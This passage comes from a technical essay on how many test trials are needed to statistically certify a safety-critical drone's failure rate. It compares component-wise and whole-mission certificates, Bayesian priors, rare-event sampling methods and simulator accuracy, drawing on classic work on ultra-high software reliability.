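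| Error probability spent | All recorded shares fit the confidence budget | The record contains every test |
| Results disclosed | The share is small enough for the recorded disclosures | The developers learned nothing in other ways |

Some of this trust can move from the developers to an independent party that keeps the held-out data on its own server and runs every test there. The server can record each test automatically and return only a pass or a fail. The developers then can't run a test in secret unless they have a copy of the data. But the people who recorded the missions may remember that many of the flights near the coast were foggy, and if they mentioned this to the detector team, they would disclose information about the held-out data without the server recording it.

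Checking that the data match real operation is harder to delegate to a proof checker. Kawamoto and colleagues divide the justification of a statistical belief into whether the test method is valid, whether the population meets the required conditions, and whether the program uses the test correctly. Their derivations establish only correct use. They take the methods from textbooks and leave people to confirm the conditions by hand, because there is no general way to prove facts about an unknown population. For the drone, someone who knows the routes, seasons and pilots has to judge whether the 309,300 recorded missions resemble the ones it will fly.

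## How many samples does an end-to-end guarantee need?

The detector's entry in the record above requires about 309,000 missions, including an allowance for repairs, and the proof needs 29 more entries like it. To find how many trials the guarantee requires without that allowance, suppose that every component passes its first test. Each component then needs about ln(1/δᵢ)/εᵢ failure-free trials.

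| What the developers test | Failure bound | Error probability | Trials per test | All trials, with separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole missions | 1/1,000 | 1% | 4,603 | 4,603 |
| 30 components, failure budget divided | 1/30,000 | 1% | 138,000 | 4.1 million |
| 30 components, both budgets divided | 1/30,000 | 1/3,000 | 240,000 | 7.2 million |

Dividing the failure budget among k certificates makes each test k times as long, while dividing the confidence budget adds only a number of trials that grows with the logarithm of k. If the developers divided only the confidence budget, each test would take about 8,000 trials, but the proof would then allow failures on up to 3% of missions.

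If each certificate has its own sample, the total number of trials grows even faster, as k², because each of the k tests needs k times as many trials. Thirty certificates therefore need 900 times as many trials as a single test of whole missions.

### One certificate for the sum

Many of these samples are needed only to prove 30 separate bounds. The safety proof requires only a bound on the sum, p₁ + … + p₃₀ ≤ 1/1,000, which the developers can test directly.

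Suppose they run n trials of each component, using 30 independent samples, and accept the drone only if no component ever fails. The probability of acceptance is

(1 − p₁)^n · … · (1 − p₃₀)^n ≤ e^(−n(p₁ + … + p₃₀)),

because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p). If the sum exceeds 1/1,000, this is less than e^(−n/1,000), which falls below 1% at n = 4,606. So 4,606 trials per component are enough, or about 138,000 in total instead of 4.1 million.

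The intersection–union test needs more samples because it is based only on the chance that a single bad component fails its own test, not on the chance that one of the others fails first. In Berger's worst case, one component barely misses its bound and the others are excellent. That component's certificate is then false, but the drone is still well within its failure budget.

Components that run on the same recordings don't have independent samples, but the calculation still works if the developers test them as one component.

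However, the certificate covers only this combination of components. It shows that the detector fails on at most 1 mission in 1,000, not 1 in 30,000, so it would be of little use to another project that needs a much lower failure probability. It also doesn't show the developers which component fails less often than it is allowed to. If they want 30 certificates that they can publish, reuse or trade off against one another, they need 30 times as many samples.

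### Dividing the failure budget by cost

For certificates that stand alone, equal failure bounds are rarely the cheapest choice. Let cᵢ be the cost of one trial of component i, and let every test have the same error probability. The total cost is then

ln(1/δᵢ) · (c₁/ε₁ + … + c_k/ε_k).

Increasing εᵢ by a small amount x saves about ln(1/δᵢ) · cᵢx/εᵢ². In the cheapest division of the failure budget, this saving must be the same for every component, because otherwise the developers could save money by moving some of the budget from one component to another. So cᵢ/εᵢ² is also the same for every component, and each failure bound εᵢ should be proportional to √cᵢ.

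Suppose a system has two components, a failure budget of 1 in 1,000, and δ = 1% for each test. A trial of the first component costs 1 unit because it only replays a recording. A trial of the second costs 100 units because it requires a flight.

| | Equal bounds | Bounds proportional to √cᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Failure bound, recordings | 1/2,000 | 1/11,000 |
| Failure bound, flights | 1/2,000 | 1/1,100 |
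| Recordings needed | 9,200 | 50,700 |
| Flights needed | 9,200 | 5,070 |
| Total cost | 930,000 | 557,000 |

The cheap component gets a failure bound one tenth as large as the other's, and the total cost falls by 40%. A single certificate for the sum would cost 465,000. It needs the same number of trials for every component, regardless of cost, because all the excess risk could be in the component tested least.

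For the inspection drone with one component that costs 29 times as much to test as any other, the square-root rule gives that component a failure bound of about 1/6,400 and each of the others about 1/34,400. This saves 32%, compared with 13% from dividing the confidence budget unequally. If the developers divide both budgets, the earlier rule for the confidence budget (shares proportional to cᵢ/εᵢ) also gives shares roughly proportional to √cᵢ.

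The square-root rule assumes that each component has its own samples. If several components run on the same recordings, the one with the strictest bound determines how many recordings the developers need, so equal bounds are best for those components.

### Will a good drone pass?

Zero-failure tests limit what statisticians call the consumer's risk, that a bad drone passes, but not the producer's risk, that a good one fails.

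Suppose every component is ten times safer than required and fails on 1 mission in 300,000. In 138,000 trials it fails 0.46 times on average, so it passes with probability 0.01^0.1, or 63%. If the tests are independent, the probability that all 30 pass is

(0.01^0.1)³⁰ = 0.01³,

which is one in a million. With both budgets divided, it is about one in 27 billion. For zero-failure tests to approve the drone 90% of the time, each component would have to be about 1,300 times safer than its bound, with one failure in 39 million missions.

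The developers therefore need a plan that tolerates some failures. For all 30 components to pass with probability 90%, each must pass with probability 0.9^(1/30), or 99.65%. The table shows the options when each test has an error probability of 1% and the components are ten times safer than required.

| Failures allowed per component | Trials per component | One component passes | All 30 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
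| 0 | 138,000 | 63.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 199,000 | 85.7% | 1% |
| 2 | 252,000 | 94.7% | 19% |
| 3 | 301,000 | 98.1% | 56% |
| 4 | 348,000 | 99.3% | 82% |
| 5 | 393,000 | 99.8% | 93% |

The first plan to reach 90% allows five failures in 393,000 trials. That is almost three times as many trials as the zero-failure test needs, and the whole drone takes 11.8 million trials if each component has separate samples. If the developers also divide the confidence budget, they need about 637,000 trials per component and can allow seven failures.

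The certificate for the sum does much better here too. With 4,606 trials per component and no failures allowed, the same drone passes 63% of the time. With 8,406 trials per component and up to two failures allowed in total, it passes 95% of the time. Testing whole missions takes about as many flights for the same result.

### When component tests pay

A test of whole missions needs few trials and would also catch failures that the safety proof overlooks. Component tests can still be better, most obviously because their trials are cheaper. Thirty zero-failure tests with separate samples cost less than 4,603 flights if a flight costs more than 900 times as much as an average component trial. A component trial that only replays a recording through a neural network may well be that cheap. With the certificate for the sum, it is enough for a flight to cost 30 times as much as a component trial.

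Proving some of the premises outright can save even more. Suppose the developers proved 20 of the drone's 30 premises. The other ten could then have failure bounds of 1/10,000 each, and each would take 46,000 trials to test instead of 138,000. The total would fall from 4.1 million trials to 460,000, because there would be a third as many tests, each a third as long. Johnson and Butler recommend something similar to designers of aircraft computers in *Design for Validation*. They argue that a reliability analysis is tractable only if it has to model few interacting components separately.

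A proof can also cover some of the situations instead of some of the components, as in ScenicProver's drone study. The roadmap by He and colleagues is based on this division. Developers first prove that the system is safe in a region of scenarios, then use statistics to bound the risk outside it. If a proof covered 90% of the inspection drone's missions, the other 10% could fail at a rate of up to 1 in 100 without exceeding the failure budget. Showing that they meet this limit takes 459 failure-free missions from outside the region, provided the developers know that the proof covers 90%.

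Evidence about one component can also remain valid when another component changes. Suppose the developers expect to update the detector ten times and want all 11 versions of the drone covered by the same 1% error probability. Each version then gets 1/1,100, which requires about 7,000 trials per test. Testing whole missions would take about 77,000 flights in total. With certificates for the sum, the developers would need 77,000 recordings for the detector but only one set of 7,000 trials for each of the other components. This works as long as the developers have learned nothing from the old data except that every test passed, and the updates don't change the situations that the other components face.

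### One failure in a million

A drone that flies over crowds might need a failure budget of 1 in a million missions. Every sample size then grows by a factor of 1,000. Whole-mission testing needs 4.6 million failure-free flights, and 30 separate certificates need 138 million trials each if only the failure budget is divided among them, or 240 million each if the confidence budget is divided too. A fleet that flies 1,000 missions a day would complete the original 4,603 flights in under five days, but would take more than 12 years to complete 4.6 million. Making the confidence budget 1,000 times smaller instead would increase the original 4,603 flights only to about 11,500.

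Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. If the cars had fatal accidents at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much more frequent, so a few million miles could be enough to certify those rates.

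The requirements for aircraft are even stricter. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a computer that is allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. At that rate, its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after 114 years on average.

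They also examine whether developers can save time by extrapolating from how much a program improves with each bug repair. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs. But the last of those 23 bugs would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

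Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Unless the developers can assume that two cameras fail independently, they have to show that both fail together on at most 1 mission in a million, which again takes 4.6 million missions. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence at such low failure rates but can't confirm it.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns from a real project. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each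 caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can certify, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other writers have credited them with one. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing a project can pay for. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed a failure probability of 1 in a billion per demand, compared with 1 in 10 million for a reactor planned 20 years earlier. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical systems, but also says that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

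### Prior evidence

One reply is that developers know more about a system than just its test results. They may have built similar systems before or checked the design in other ways. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge as a prior distribution over the failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ missions without a failure, the probability of surviving t more is

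((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

They represent complete ignorance by a = 1 and b = 0, which reduces the formula to t₀/(t₀ + t). The drone that completed 4,603 missions then has only a 50% chance of completing another 4,603. This is consistent with its certificate, because with the same prior, the probability that its failure rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 is 1%, equal to the error probability of the zero-failure test.

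By the same formula, a strong prior can contribute far more to the result than the test does. With a = 1, the median number of missions until the first failure is b before the test and b + t₀ after it, so each successful mission adds one mission to the median. To reach a median of a million after 4,603 missions, the developers would have to start with a median of about 995,000, and the test would contribute less than half a percent of the final figure.

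A good record on earlier projects provides only a modest prior. If a company starts with no knowledge of how reliable its method is, and the method succeeds on its first n projects, the expected probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this calculation optimistic, because it assumes the new project resembles the old ones.

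Prior evidence can also support the claim that a program has no faults at all. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practices and formal proofs support this claim better than they support any particular failure rate. Suppose the developers are 90% sure that the drone never fails, and assume the worst case for the other 10%, a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000. About 2,400 failure-free missions, roughly half the usual number, then reduce the probability that the drone is unsafe to 1%. If the developers were 99% sure, they wouldn't need any missions, because that probability would already be 1%.

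This argument can save a lot of testing, but only if someone can justify the 90% or the 99%. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody systematically recorded how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. The argument is even weaker for learned components. Bensalem and colleagues point out that failures of machine-learning models are very easy to find, and doubt that a perfect model exists for any real application. A cable detector that has already missed a few cables in training has a probability of perfection close to zero.

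### Sampling the dangerous cases

Developers can also learn more from each trial by choosing situations where failures are more likely. He et al. name several methods for this as directions for research, but don't measure how many trials the methods would save.

Importance sampling draws simulated missions from a distribution Q that makes dangerous situations more likely than they are under the operating distribution P. It corrects for this by giving each mission x the weight P(x)/Q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed missions, divided by the total number of missions drawn.

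Suppose fog occurs on 1 real mission in 100, and the developers include it in half of their simulations. A foggy mission then has a weight of 0.02, and a clear one has a weight of 1.98. If the drone can fail only in fog, a failure budget of 1 in a million allows it to fail on 1 foggy mission in 10,000. Certifying this takes about 46,000 foggy missions. Because half of the simulations are clear, the developers need about 92,000 in total, instead of 4.6 million.

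But if the drone can also fail in clear weather, the new distribution makes those failures about half as frequent in the sample. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in a million wherever the failures occur, the developers would need 9.1 million failure-free simulations, almost twice as many as with ordinary sampling. No distribution can make every possible failure more frequent, because making some situations more common makes others rarer. The developers can get by with fewer simulations only if they know where failures can't happen, which they could learn by proving that the drone is safe in clear weather. They would also need evidence that fog occurs on at most 1 mission in 100.

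Splitting divides a rare event into several more likely steps. A simulated drone might have to come within 12 metres of the cable, then 10, then 8, and so on down to 2. Whenever a simulation reaches one of these distances, the computer saves its state and starts many new simulations from there. If each of six steps has a probability of 1/10, the probability of all six is 1 in a million. With 500 independent simulations per step, 3,000 in total, the estimate would have a standard error of about a third of the true value.

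The simulations aren't fully independent, however, because many start from the same few saved states. The method also works well only if failures develop gradually. If the detector suddenly fails while the drone is still far from the cable, the drone's distance doesn't indicate the danger, and none of the saved states may include the situation that causes the crash. Subset simulation, which He and colleagues suggest for failures that result from a chain of events, uses a similar product of conditional probabilities.

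Extreme value theory doesn't require any observed failures. Developers record how close the drone came to the cable on each mission, fit a standard family of distributions to the closest approaches, and extrapolate to distances below 2 metres. He and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind this family often don't hold in practice and that errors in the fitted parameters can distort the result. A safety proof that used this extrapolation would have to include the shape of the tail as another premise.

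### Faster simulation

Developers may be able to simulate millions of missions by using many computers. The baseline in ScenicProver's drone study completed 1,752 simulations in 8 hours. At that speed, 4.6 million simulations would take about 2.4 years, but 1,000 such computers could finish them in less than a day. Butler and Finelli doubted in 1993 that accelerated testing could help with real-time systems, partly because checking whether each output is correct often takes longer than producing it. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but were more concerned about whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results could be trusted.

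The simulator has to be as accurate as the guarantee, because more simulations reduce only the sampling error. In He and colleagues' condition for meeting a failure budget, errors in the simulated machine and environment also count against the budget, so for a budget of 1 in a million, those errors must total less than 1 in a million. Suppose the simulator contains no birds, and a bird brings down the real drone on 1 mission in 100,000. All 4.6 million simulated missions could succeed, although the real failure rate would be at least ten times the budget. The developers would have to fly about 460,000 real missions to have a 99% chance of encountering this failure at least once.

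He and colleagues suggest measuring such gaps with real data and improving the simulator where they are largest. This works best for gaps that occur often enough to appear in the data. For rarer ones, developers have to rely on engineers to think of everything the simulator leaves out.

Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't need such a low failure rate. Guidelines for British nuclear plants at the time didn't allow claims that safety-critical software had a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand, so the plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The drone's operator could close off the ground below the flight path. If people are in danger in at most 1 of every 1,000 crashes, a crash rate of 1 in 1,000 missions keeps the risk of injury to 1 in a million, and the developers can certify that crash rate with 4,603 flights. But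 the closure has to work on the missions that end in a crash, not just on an average mission, because a strong wind could both bring down the drone and blow down the barriers.
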